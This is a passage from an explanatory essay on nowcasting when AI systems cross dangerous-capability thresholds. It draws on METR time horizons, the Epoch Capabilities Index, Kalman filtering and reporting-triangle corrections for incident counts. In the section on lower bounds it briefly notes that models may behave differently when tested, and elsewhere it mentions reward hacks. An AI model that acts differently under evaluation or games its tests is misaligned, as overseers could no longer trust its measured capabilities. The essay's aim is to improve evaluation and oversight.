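The new version generally lowered the scores of weak models and raised those of strong ones. Costa compared the scores of seven models tested on both versions, using a logarithmic scale. If the versions had differed only by a constant factor, the line relating new scores to old ones would have had a slope of 1, and an analyst could have converted every old score by multiplying it by the same number. The estimated slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a doubling on the old version corresponds to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one.

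Joining the two series can therefore give a misleading growth rate. Between this version of GPT-4 and GPT-5, the time horizon grew about 16-fold on version 1.0 and 59-fold on version 1.1. Combining GPT-4's score from version 1.0 with GPT-5's from version 1.1 gives 25-fold growth. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 also changed, from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates used slightly different sets of models.

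Seven models are too few to establish a reliable conversion. Costa calculated that the slope would have to differ from 1 by about 25% for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 10% difference would require about 31 models with scores on both versions. Costa also treated the old scores as exact, although their confidence intervals are wide.

The two versions should therefore stay separate in the record. When testers introduce a new version, they can run a range of weak and strong older models on it, and the analyst can use the models with scores on both versions to estimate a conversion and its uncertainty. Testers have to run the older models before developers withdraw them.

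### Why a result is usually a lower bound

A model that completes a task has the necessary ability, unless it cheated or the scoring was wrong. A failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because it might have succeeded with better tools or more time. Most evaluation results therefore give a lower bound on what a model can do.

Elicitation can greatly affect evaluation results. AISI compared models in a basic set-up with models using the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and organises its work). On a programming benchmark in late 2024, the average success rate with the best scaffold was almost 40% higher than that of the strongest model in the basic set-up. The gap had narrowed in AISI's most recent tests. AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate models' maximum capabilities.

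The effect isn't always so large. When METR ran o3 on the same tasks with two testing systems, it measured a time horizon of 94 minutes with one and 78 minutes with the other. On its newer set of tasks, the two systems gave almost identical results. A small computing budget can also hide an ability, because a model may run out of tokens before it finishes a task. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested.

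Saturation limits even a well-run test. METR estimates a time horizon by modelling the probability that a model completes a task as

*P*(success) = *σ*(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)).

Here, *t* is the time the task takes a human expert, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks become longer. The logistic function *σ* turns the result into a probability, which equals 50% when *t* = *h*. To estimate *h*, METR needs both tasks the model often fails and tasks it usually completes. Version 1.1 had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none longer than 30 hours.

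METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. On the same day, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a capability threshold were set at a time horizon of 40 hours, we couldn't tell from this result whether the model had crossed it or was well below it.

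The record should give this result as "at least 16 hours". Statisticians call a value censored when they know only that it lies beyond some limit. If an analyst entered exactly 16 hours for both this model and a stronger successor, progress would falsely appear to have stopped, because the test cannot measure beyond that limit.

A fitted time horizon can also be too high, because it's estimated from a curve and isn't a record of the longest task completed. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval that Understanding AI, an online publication, gave as 5 to 66 hours. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to nine hours, even though the altered results were better. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the original curve, which increased the task length at which it predicted 50% success.

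Other reasonable choices also lowered the estimate. Using only METR's private tasks reduced it to about seven hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks. Errors in estimated task lengths probably also raise the time horizons of the strongest models. An analyst should therefore treat a completed task as a lower bound on capability, but allow for error in both directions when using a fitted score.

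### How testing falls behind

Capability can also advance beyond what tests can measure if evaluators build too few difficult ones. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a mathematical model to study how this could delay the discovery that a threshold has been crossed.

They assume that evaluators can arrange tests on a single scale of danger, *y*. At each level, a sensitivity rate, *r*(*y*), describes how readily the tests detect that an AI system has reached it. The evaluators' estimate, *ŷ*, is the highest level that any test detects. A test for a level above the system's true danger, *y*ₜ, always fails, so the tests never produce a false alarm. These assumptions give

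P(*ŷ* ≤ *y*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*),

where the integral runs from *y* to *y*ₜ. The chance of missing a crossing therefore depends on how far the system has passed the threshold and how sensitive the tests are between the threshold and the system's true level.

Suppose a system is one unit past the threshold. If the tests' sensitivity is 2 throughout that unit, they have a 14% chance of missing the crossing. If it is 0.5, the chance is 61%. An analyst who starts with even odds that the system is one unit past the threshold or still below it should therefore lower the probability of a crossing to 12% after a negative result from the more sensitive tests, but only to 38% after one from the less sensitive tests.

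Bova and colleagues illustrate the problem with a danger scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5, and AI systems that advance one unit per period. They compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. In some cases, the sensitivity of both sets drops to a low level once danger exceeds 6, perhaps because evaluators lacked the resources to build harder tests. The table shows the chance that each set never detects the crossing.

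| Case | More sensitive tests | Less sensitive tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity stays constant | Close to 0 | Just under 10% |
| Sensitivity drops above 6 | About 10% | About 40% |
| Sensitivity drops above 6, and the threshold is higher than 6 | Over 80% | Over 80% |

When sensitivity is constant, the average delay for detected crossings is half a period with the more sensitive tests and 1.5 periods with the others. The drop in sensitivity hardly changes these averages, because they exclude crossings that the tests never detect. An analyst who measured delays only in known cases could therefore think testing was working well while it missed many crossings.

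If evaluators concentrate on very dangerous abilities and have sensitive tests only above level 6, they greatly underestimate the danger until AI systems pass that level. They then detect the crossing about one period later than they would with sensitive tests at every level, and they have seen little of the trend leading up to it.

Competition can cause this kind of gap. In a simulation by Bova and colleagues, companies invest heavily in tests at first, then cut back as AI systems become more capable and the rewards for releasing them grow. The early tests keep the estimate accurate for a while, and its error shrinks. AI systems then move beyond those tests, and the estimate falls far behind just past the threshold. A good early record could therefore convince people that they understand the danger shortly before the tests stop detecting it. The researchers recommend dividing the testing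 budget between abilities near the current frontier and more severe ones, and starting early, because a delay leaves evaluators with more tests to build in less time.

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* uses illustrative numbers and acknowledges that measuring the sensitivity of real tests is usually difficult. Its single danger scale is also a strong simplification. For example, a model might be able to design a biological agent but not produce it, and Anthropic's higher biological threshold requires both. The paper also assumes there are no false alarms, which leaves out reward hacks and fitted scores that are too high.

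The simulations also assume that new tests give results independent of older tests at the same level of danger. But evaluators may use the same tools, prompts and computing budgets for both. The new tests could then miss the same abilities as the old ones, and adding them would shorten the detection delay by less than in the simulations.

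## Combining frequent and rare measurements in one model

Scores on ordinary benchmarks often appear within days of a model's release, but a thorough dangerous-capability evaluation may happen only a few times a year. To combine the two with mixed-frequency models from economics, an analyst first needs a common scale, because 70% on a mathematics test and 70% on a hacking test don't represent the same ability.

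### A common scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses an equation from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to put models and benchmarks on one scale:

score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)).

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function is *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. With a slope of 1, the predicted score is 73% for a model one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units above, and 98% at four. Each extra unit adds less to the score, which is why a nearly saturated benchmark gives little information about the strongest models. The slope depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a small gain in capability takes a model from failing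 most of them to passing most of them.

A computer finds all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by choosing the values that best reproduce the observed scores. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through a third model that shares a benchmark with each.

The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test, to zero and its slope to 1. On Epoch AI's published index, which uses larger numbers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150. A score of 150 has no meaning on its own, so to place a capability threshold on the scale, an analyst has to find out which models had the dangerous ability and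 which lacked it, then look up their scores.

Epoch AI also rescales scores on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero, and it corrects for known faults in the questions. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers. When a model has several scores on one test, for example at different levels of thinking effort, Epoch AI keeps the highest. This suits an index of what models can do at their best, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, and more so for models with more scores.

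The difficulty of a new frontier benchmark is also hard to estimate when almost every model fails it, because the scores all lie on the flat, lower part of the logistic curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high. A model that suddenly did well on one of them could then receive too large a jump in estimated capability.

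One number also can't describe every skill. Claude models scored above the fitted equation's predictions on a programming benchmark and below them on an image-interpretation benchmark, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. This matters for safety because a capability threshold usually concerns one skill. ECI includes Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, but nothing like the laboratory trials or planning exercises that developers use to judge biological risk.

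### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's time horizon uses almost the same equation. The logarithm of a model's time horizon replaces *C*, and the logarithm of the time a person needs for a task replaces *D*. But METR gets a task's difficulty by timing people, whereas ECI infers it from AI models' scores. This makes a time horizon easier to understand, provided that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI.

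The capability and time-horizon scales agree fairly well. The Rosetta Stone paper fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of METR's models, then tested it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for the science test GPQA Diamond alone. But ECI and the time horizon aren't independent evidence, because METR's time horizons are now one of ECI's 59 inputs.

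In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR's equation assumes that a task's difficulty increases by the same amount each time the human time it requires doubles. To test this assumption, Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to the data, which let the size of the increase vary but never let difficulty fall as tasks became longer.

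The curve was close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, where tasks that took people longer were hardly more difficult for AI. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their method by splitting the tasks into five groups, fitting the model to four groups at a time and predicting success on the fifth. Their estimates beat a strong version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from AI systems with time horizons between two and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, which matter most for a nowcast, the old and new methods gave nearly identical curves. A more serious worry is that a flat or steep stretch could exist beyond the longest current tasks,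 which nobody will know until testers build and run longer ones.

Their analysis also shows that an analyst who treats repeated runs of a task as independent could easily overstate the amount of evidence. If the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. METR reports a similar pattern for GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running a model six times on one task therefore provides much less information than running it once on each of six tasks.

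The human times are uncertain too. When METR launched version 1.1 of its test, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the others. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this kind of uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the time horizons themselves by 2.3.

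A nowcast of a crossing depends on the level, so this is less reassuring for a nowcast than it might be for a forecast of the pace of progress. If time horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 equals nearly five months of progress, so an analyst could know the growth rate well and still misdate a crossing by that much in either direction. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could affect the estimated growth rate. The public data aren't enough to tell whether it did.

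METR's update of November 20, 2026 adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In the update, Kinniment and colleagues reported that research abilities were becoming harder to measure. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

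These results matter for thresholds on automated research because a research team has to choose good questions as well as write code. Coding tests are easy to score, so they supply most of the frequent data, but a nowcast based only on them could date the crossing too early. A useful model also has to include tests of judgement, which are rare because people have to score them.

### Three ways to combine the data

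The bridge equation, which GDPNow uses, is the simplest way to connect frequent and rare data. It takes the form

*y*ₜ = *a* + *b*·*x̄*ₜ + *e*ₜ,

where *y*ₜ is growth in a quarter, *x̄*ₜ is the average of a monthly series over that quarter, and *e*ₜ is the error. The economist estimates *a* and *b* from past quarters.

For AI, *y* could be a model's score on an expensive biology evaluation and *x* its score on a capability index. Suppose that, among models with both results, the biology score was about 2*x* − 250. A new model with an index score of 158 would then have a predicted biology score of 66%, available before anyone ran the evaluation. The method is easy to check, but it needs enough models with both results and assumes the relationship holds for models stronger than those in the sample.

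A simple average gives each month equal weight, although the latest month may be more informative. Eric Ghysels and co-authors developed mixed data sampling, or MIDAS, to estimate the weights instead. A MIDAS regression has the form

*y*ₜ = *a* + *b* Σₖ *w*ₖ *x*ₜ₋ₖ + *e*ₜ,

where *k* counts the months back from the end of the quarter and the weights *w*ₖ add up to 1. Estimating a separate weight for every month would require a lot of data, so a common version derives them all from two numbers:

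*w*ₖ = exp(*θ*₁*k* + *θ*₂*k*²) / Σⱼ exp(*θ*₁*j* + *θ*₂*j*²).

If *θ*₁ is −0.69 and *θ*₂ is zero, each month counts half as much as the one after it. With three months of data, the weights are 57%, 29% and 14%. The same two parameters could produce weights for 90 days.

MIDAS suits series that arrive on a regular schedule, such as a monthly count of AI-assisted attacks, better than benchmark scores, which cluster around model releases. It also needs many past values of the rare series, and quarterly evaluations since the start of 2023 would provide only about 15.

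A state-space model handles irregular data better. It separates the quantity of interest, which nobody observes directly, from the noisy measurements of it. A simple version has two equations:

*x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁ + *g* + *η*ₜ

*y*ᵢₜ = *a*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ*x*ₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ.

In the upper equation, latent capability *x* grows each month by *g* plus an unpredictable amount *η*. The lower equation links capability to the score on test *i*. The loading *λ*ᵢ is how much the score rises when capability rises by one point, *a*ᵢ adjusts for the test's own scale, and *ε*ᵢₜ is the measurement error. This is a dynamic factor model, the economists' term for a system in which one or a few hidden quantities drive many observed series.

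Roberto Mariano and Yasutomo Murasawa used this approach in 2003 to combine monthly and quarterly data. They treated quarterly GDP as a monthly series with two values missing out of every three, and they connected quarterly growth *y* to unobserved monthly growth *x* with the approximation

*y*ₜ = ⅓*x*ₜ + ⅔*x*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ₋₂ + ⅔*x*ₜ₋₃ + ⅓*x*ₜ₋₄.

The weights follow from comparing one quarter's average with the previous quarter's. Growth in the first month of a quarter raises output in all three months, so it counts in full, while growth in the last month raises output only in that month, so it counts for a third. An AI evaluation measures a model at one point instead of over a quarter, so an analyst doesn't need these weights. But missing values can be treated the same way. In a month without an evaluation, the state-space model has one fewer measurement to use, and its estimate becomes less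 certain.

In a 2008 paper, Domenico Giannone, Lucrezia Reichlin and David Small applied a similar model to about 200 US economic series. They summarised the series in a few common factors, updated the estimate each time the government released data, and measured how much each release contributed. Their method can handle a ragged edge because it can add each series' latest value whenever it arrives.

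### How one new result changes the estimate

The Kalman filter is the standard procedure for updating a state-space model. It first predicts the present from the last estimate, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. Let the prediction be *m*, with variance *V*, and let the new reading be *y*, with error variance *R*. The correction is

*K* = *V* / (*V* + *R*)

new estimate = *m* + *K*(*y* − *m*)

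new variance = (1 − *K*)*V*.

The gain, *K*, is the weight given to the new reading. It is close to 1 when the prediction is uncertain and the test is precise, and close to 0 in the opposite case.

In an invented example, a thorough evaluation puts the frontier at 155 on a capability index, with a standard deviation of 2 (a variance of 4). The analyst expects capability to grow by 1.25 points a month, and adds 0.25 to the variance each month to allow for unpredictable changes. After two months, the prediction is 157.5, with a variance of 4.5.

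A company then releases a new model, which scores 161 on a quick test. The test's error has a standard deviation of 3, or a variance of 9. The gain is 4.5 / (4.5 + 9), or one third. The score was 3.5 points higher than predicted, so the estimate rises by a third of that, to 158.7. The variance falls from 4.5 to 3, which gives a standard deviation of 1.7. If the threshold is exactly 160, the chance that the frontier is above it is about 22%.

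An analyst who relied only on the quick test would have put the chance at 63%, while one who ignored it would have put it at 12%. The table continues the example for another month, until a second thorough evaluation gives a reading of 159.

| Point in time | Estimate | Standard deviation | Chance of being above 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first thorough evaluation | 155.0 | 2.0 | 1% |
| Two months later, before the quick test | 157.5 | 2.1 | 12% |
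| After the quick test reads 161 | 158.7 | 1.7 | 22% |
| One month later, before new results | 159.9 | 1.8 | 48% |
| After a thorough evaluation reads 159 | 159.5 | 1.3 | 36% |

Economists call the unexpected part of a release "news". Each release moves the estimate by its surprise multiplied by its weight, and when several arrive together, their contributions add up:

change in estimate = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ (*y*ⱼ − expected *y*ⱼ).

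The last evaluation in the table was four points higher than the first, but it lowered the estimate because the analyst had expected a higher score, 159.9. A reading that matched the expected score would have left the estimate unchanged and still reduced the uncertainty. If analysts publish each test's contribution to the estimate, readers can see which test caused a change and whether the whole nowcast depends on a single one.

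The weights are right only if the errors are independent. Suppose three quick tests with the same tools and the same weak prompts had all read 161, and the analyst had treated them as independent. The estimate would have risen to 159.6 instead of 158.7, and the chance of a crossing to 38% instead of 22%. The highly similar results that Nguyen and Fithian found in repeated runs could cause this mistake. A careful analyst gives related tests a shared error in the model, so that each additional test adds less certainty than the last.

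A dangerous ability also depends on more than general capability. A model might be better or worse at virology than its index score suggests. If that difference has a standard deviation of 3 points, the 22% chance in the example becomes 35%. Adding a hundred more mathematics and coding scores would make the index more precise but leave the difference as uncertain as before. Only tests of the dangerous skill itself can reduce that uncertainty, so even a few rare evaluations are valuable.

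A dispute about research tasks shows how large such a difference can be. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons converted from ECI scores with OpenAI's and Google's figures for work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam takes this as evidence that the popular charts are badly misleading.

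Both measurements could be right despite the gap, because the tasks differ. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals that a computer can check, and METR found that success falls substantially when people judge the work as a whole. It expects time horizons across economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. But the gap is a strong reason not to infer a particular ability from a general index without test results for that ability.

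### How AI differs from GDP

GDP adds up every part of the economy, while the AI frontier is a maximum set by one model, so a poor result from a weaker model doesn't lower it. Using a maximum also creates two statistical problems that work in opposite directions.

If five companies each have a model with a true capability of 158, and each model takes a test with a standard deviation of 3, the highest of the five scores will average about 161.5. An analyst who treated that score as the frontier would overestimate it by 3.5 points, nearly three months of progress at the pace in the example.

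Now suppose the analyst has corrected for such noise and estimates each of the five models at 158, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Each model has about a 12% chance of being above the threshold of 160. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one model is above it is about 48%. To calculate this chance, the analyst can estimate every model separately, simulate many possible sets of true capabilities, and record how often the highest one passes the threshold.

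The public frontier also rises in jumps, when a company releases a better model, whereas the worked example assumed steady monthly growth. Suppose instead that the frontier has a one-in-four chance each month of jumping by five points. Average growth is still 1.25 points a month, but after two months there is a 56% chance of no jump, a 38% chance of one and a 6% chance of two. Before the quick test, the chance of being above 160 would be about 25%, compared with 12% under steady growth.

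An analyst tracking the public frontier can check whether there has been a new release and, if not, leave the estimate unchanged. The internal frontier may jump without outsiders knowing. Release schedules can also distort the trend. If a company releases five small improvements instead of one large one, that period contributes more data points and gets more weight in a fitted line.

Saturated tests also need a different formula. Suppose the quick test in the example couldn't register anything above 158, and the new AI model reached that ceiling. The statistical model should treat this result as censored, using the probability of a reading at or above 158 instead of that of a reading of exactly 158. This raises the estimate from 157.5 to 158.6, while entering exactly 158 would raise it only to 157.7. The ordinary Kalman filter can't process censored results exactly, so an analyst would use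 a simulation-based version.

AI data are also scarce. Official US quarterly GDP figures go back to 1947, which gives economists more than 300 quarters. ECI excludes models released before 2023 because it has too little data on them, and few of the 264 models it covers were the best in the world when they came out. A state-space model with ten tests has to estimate an intercept, a loading and an error variance for nearly every test. With so little data, those estimates could fit noise in the sample.

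The usual remedy is a Bayesian model, which starts with plausible ranges for these quantities and uses the data to narrow them. It can also assume that similar tests behave similarly unless the results suggest otherwise. But the analyst's starting assumptions have a large influence on the answer, so anyone publishing a nowcast should show how it changes under different ones.

### Choosing the trend

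Between thorough evaluations, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares several possible trends in ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. They included a straight line, a line that could bend once, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and several curves that accelerate continuously. The steepest of these, a hyperbola, would reach infinity on a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the later results, then added one data point and repeated. It judged accuracy mainly by the average error over the following six months.

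Progress on three of the four measures had accelerated compared with a single straight line from 2023. Across those three, two lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

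Progress on WeirdML had not accelerated. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused recent training on that kind of problem. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. Biological work may not have sped up as much, so an analyst shouldn't automatically apply ECI's recent growth rate to a biological threshold.

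Another invented example shows how much the choice matters. A thorough evaluation put the frontier at 155 six months ago, and no results have arrived since. The uncertainty grows as before, to a standard deviation of 2.3.

| Assumed trend | Growth | Estimate today | Chance of being above 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line through old and new data | 0.75 points a month | 159.5 | 42% |
| A broken line, using only the faster recent pace | 1.25 points a month | 162.5 | 86% |
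| An accelerating curve | 1.35 points in the first month, rising by 0.1 each month | 164.6 | 98% |

The three analysts agree about the last evaluation and disagree only about what has happened since. Their answers on whether the threshold has been crossed range from less likely than not to almost certain. The highest and lowest estimates would have been only 0.6 points apart one month after the evaluation, but after six months they are 5.1 points apart. A new evaluation would do far more to settle the disagreement than choosing a better curve.

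Until then, an analyst can average the three answers, giving more weight to trends that have predicted well. With equal weights, the chance would be 75%. The separate answers should appear beside the average, because the average alone would hide the disagreement.

Long-run trends have already misled careful forecasters. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast Cotra made on January 14, when the best measured time horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra forecast 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, though this estimate was very uncertain. By March 5, Cotra, who by then worked at METR, considered the forecast much too low.

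An analyst could try to detect an acceleration as it happens and switch to the new trend. The Rosetta Stone paper tested this with simulated data. Its method fits a line with one break and raises an alarm if the later slope is at least twice the earlier one. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months when all models sped up. But it raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, and in up to 54% under some conditions.

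In the real data, the method placed a break in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The new pace was 1.95 times the old one, just short of the level needed for an alarm. That date is several months before the first reasoning models, which suggests that the method can find a real change but date it poorly.

With so many false alarms, one alarm should change an analyst's mind only moderately. Suppose the analyst starts with a 20% chance that progress has recently doubled in speed, and that the method catches 90% of real doublings. An alarm raises that chance to only 37%. This would justify giving the faster trend more weight in the average and ordering a thorough evaluation, but not abandoning the slower trend.

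## Correcting for incidents and results not yet reported

When a month has no evaluation, a state-space model can treat the value as missing. Incident counts are harder to handle because the latest month has a value, but it is too low. Companies are still investigating some of that month's incidents, and nobody has written about others yet. Recent events look rarer than they were because the record contains only those already reported, a problem statisticians call right truncation.

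Insurers developed the usual correction because they had to set money aside for accidents that had happened but not yet led to a claim. *Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak in Germany, 2011* (Höhle and an der Heiden, 2014) traces its later use in medicine, including estimates of AIDS cases in the 1980s.

### The reporting triangle

The correction starts with a table that counts events by the date they occurred and how long they took to be reported. It is called a reporting triangle because its unknown values fill one corner. This invented example shows AI incidents as an analyst would see them at the end of November, assuming every report arrives within two months.

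| Month of incident | Reported the same month | Reported one month later | Reported two months later | Reports so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 16 | 12 | 12 | 40 |
| October | 20 | 15 | Not yet known | 35 |
| November | 20 | Not yet known | Not yet known | 20 |

Judging by the totals, incidents appear to have halved since September. To check, the analyst estimates what share of reports arrives within each length of delay, starting with the longest. Of September's 40 reports, 12 took two months, so 70% arrived sooner. September and October together had 63 reports that arrived within one month, and 36 of these (57%) arrived in the same month as the incident. The share of all reports that arrives in the same month is therefore 57% of 70%, or 40%.

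The estimated total for each month is

estimated total = reports so far / share expected by now.

| Month of incident | Reports so far | Share expected by now | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| October | 35 | 70% | 50 |
| November | 20 | 40% | 50 |

After correction, the apparent fall is a rise from 40 to 50.

Right truncation can also distort the estimate of reporting delays. Of the 95 reports received so far, 56 (59%) arrived in the same month as the incident. That share is too high because November's slow reports have not arrived yet. Using it instead of 40% would give an estimate of only 34 incidents for November.

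The correction also depends on reporting delays staying the same. Suppose a new law covers incidents from November onwards and raises the share reported in the same month from 40% to 60%. The corrected figure for November is then 33, not 50, and incidents have fallen since October. The 20 reports received by the end of November are consistent with either figure. By the end of January, about 30 more would have arrived under the old delays, but only about 13 under the new ones.

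Even if 40% is exactly right, chance affects how many reports arrive early. With 20 reports so far, a 95% range for November's true total is roughly 35 to 70, which a single corrected number would not show.

### Adding intervals and letting delays change

Höhle and an der Heiden used data from a 2011 *E. coli* outbreak in Germany to test several ways of calculating such ranges. In that outbreak, 855 people developed a dangerous kidney complication. Hospital reports passed through local and state health departments and typically reached the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, five or six days after a patient entered hospital.

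The simple ratio does badly when counts are small. If no reports have arrived for a day, it gives an estimate of zero with no uncertainty, however recent the day is. Höhle and an der Heiden's Bayesian method instead considers many possible delays and totals. The computer draws one set of delays that is plausible given the triangle and works out the share *q* of reports that should have arrived by now. For every possible total *N*, it then calculates the probability of the number of reports received so far, using

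reports so far ~ Binomial(*N*, *q*).

It combines this with the starting probability of each total. It then repeats the procedure for hundreds of possible sets of delays and averages the results to give a probability for each total.

On May 23, officials asked health departments to send in suspected cases without the usual quality checks, and delays shortened. A second Bayesian model allowed for a change in delays on that date and assumed that daily cases followed a fairly smooth curve. The table shows how the methods did on 330 nowcasts made in June and early July, judged against the final counts. The error score penalises estimates for being far from the truth and for being too uncertain.

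| Method | Average error score | True value outside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ratio, with a normal approximation | 15.23 | 16% |
| Bayesian, ignoring right truncation | 1.79 | 7% |
| Bayesian, correcting for right truncation | 1.77 | 5% |
| Bayesian, with changing delays and a smooth curve | 1.39 | 9% |

Correcting for truncation hardly improved the Bayesian method's score. Ignoring truncation made delays look too short, but the real delays had just become shorter, so two errors cancelled out. The same would happen in the invented example if an analyst used the mistaken 59% just after the law had raised the true share to 60%. The correction clearly helped when Höhle and an der Heiden simulated an outbreak with constant delays.

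The more flexible model scored best overall but not early in the outbreak, when it extended recent trends too far. It also relied on analysts knowing when reporting had changed. They can mark the date of a new law in advance, but may not notice when a company quietly changes how it investigates incidents.

McGough, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing*, avoid specifying such dates. Their model, NobBS, predicts the number of cases from week *t* that arrive after a delay of *d* weeks:

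log *λ*(*t*, *d*) = *α*(*t*) + log *β*(*d*).

Here *λ* is the expected number of reports, *α* describes the level of disease in that week, and *β* is the share of reports with that delay. The model assumes that *α* changes gradually from week to week, so earlier weeks help estimate the current one even if no reports for it have arrived. It re-estimates the delays from a moving window of recent weeks, which lets them change over time.

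McGough and colleagues compared NobBS with a version of Höhle and an der Heiden's method that left out its adjustment for a known change in delays. One test used dengue cases in Puerto Rico, only 4% of which were recorded in the week the patient fell ill. The older method made no estimate in 45% of weeks because no cases had been reported yet. In the other weeks, its typical error was more than twice that of NobBS. NobBS's 95% intervals contained the true number of cases in 87% of all weeks.

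Influenza-like illness in the United States was easier to nowcast because 82% of reports arrived in the first week. The older method's point estimates were slightly better, but its 95% intervals were so narrow that none contained the true number. NobBS's intervals all contained it, which suggests they were too wide.

NobBS did worse when early reports jumped. In August 2010, first-week dengue reports rose by 17, after usually changing by about two a week over the previous ten weeks. The model greatly overestimated that week's cases, then corrected itself the next week. Serious AI incidents are rare and slow to appear, so one early report could cause a similar overestimate.

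The moving window also has to be long enough to contain many reports but short enough to leave out old reporting habits. For dengue, the typical error was more than ten times as large with a five-week window as with one of 12 weeks or longer. But when New York City's health department used NobBS for COVID-19 in 2020, with a median delay of two days, a two-week window did better than a three-week one, according to *Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking in New York City*.

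### Eight methods tested in real time

Researchers usually test these methods on past data, already knowing what went wrong. For *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*, Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues (2023) instead collected daily nowcasts from eight independent teams between November 22, 2021 and April 29, 2022, after publishing their plan for judging the results.

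The German government used hospitalisation rates to decide on restrictions, with thresholds at 3, 6 and 9 per 100,000 people. Officials counted each patient under the date a health authority registered the positive test, even if they entered hospital weeks later. The first published figure therefore included only 50–60% of the eventual total.

Officials nevertheless applied the thresholds to that first figure because it was simple and unambiguous. This treated the states unequally, because the first day's figure included more than 75% of the final total in Bremen but less than 50% in Saxony. At those rates, a first figure of 3 meant a final figure below 4 in Bremen and above 6 in Saxony.

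Most of the eight methods reduced the error of the uncorrected figures by roughly 80%, and the best by about 90%. The best method used the number of confirmed infections as well as hospital reports, and allowed for delays of up to 84 days, whereas most teams stopped at about 40. For the most recent days, a simple average of the teams' nowcasts did best.

The teams were less successful at judging their own uncertainty. Almost all the methods' 95% intervals contained the final value less than 95% of the time. For some methods, intervals for dates four weeks in the past contained few of the final values, even though more data had arrived for those dates. Most teams had ignored very late reports, and more than 3% of the final total was still missing after 70 days. The two best-calibrated methods based their intervals on the size of their own past errors. An AI analyst could do the same after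 publishing nowcasts for long enough.

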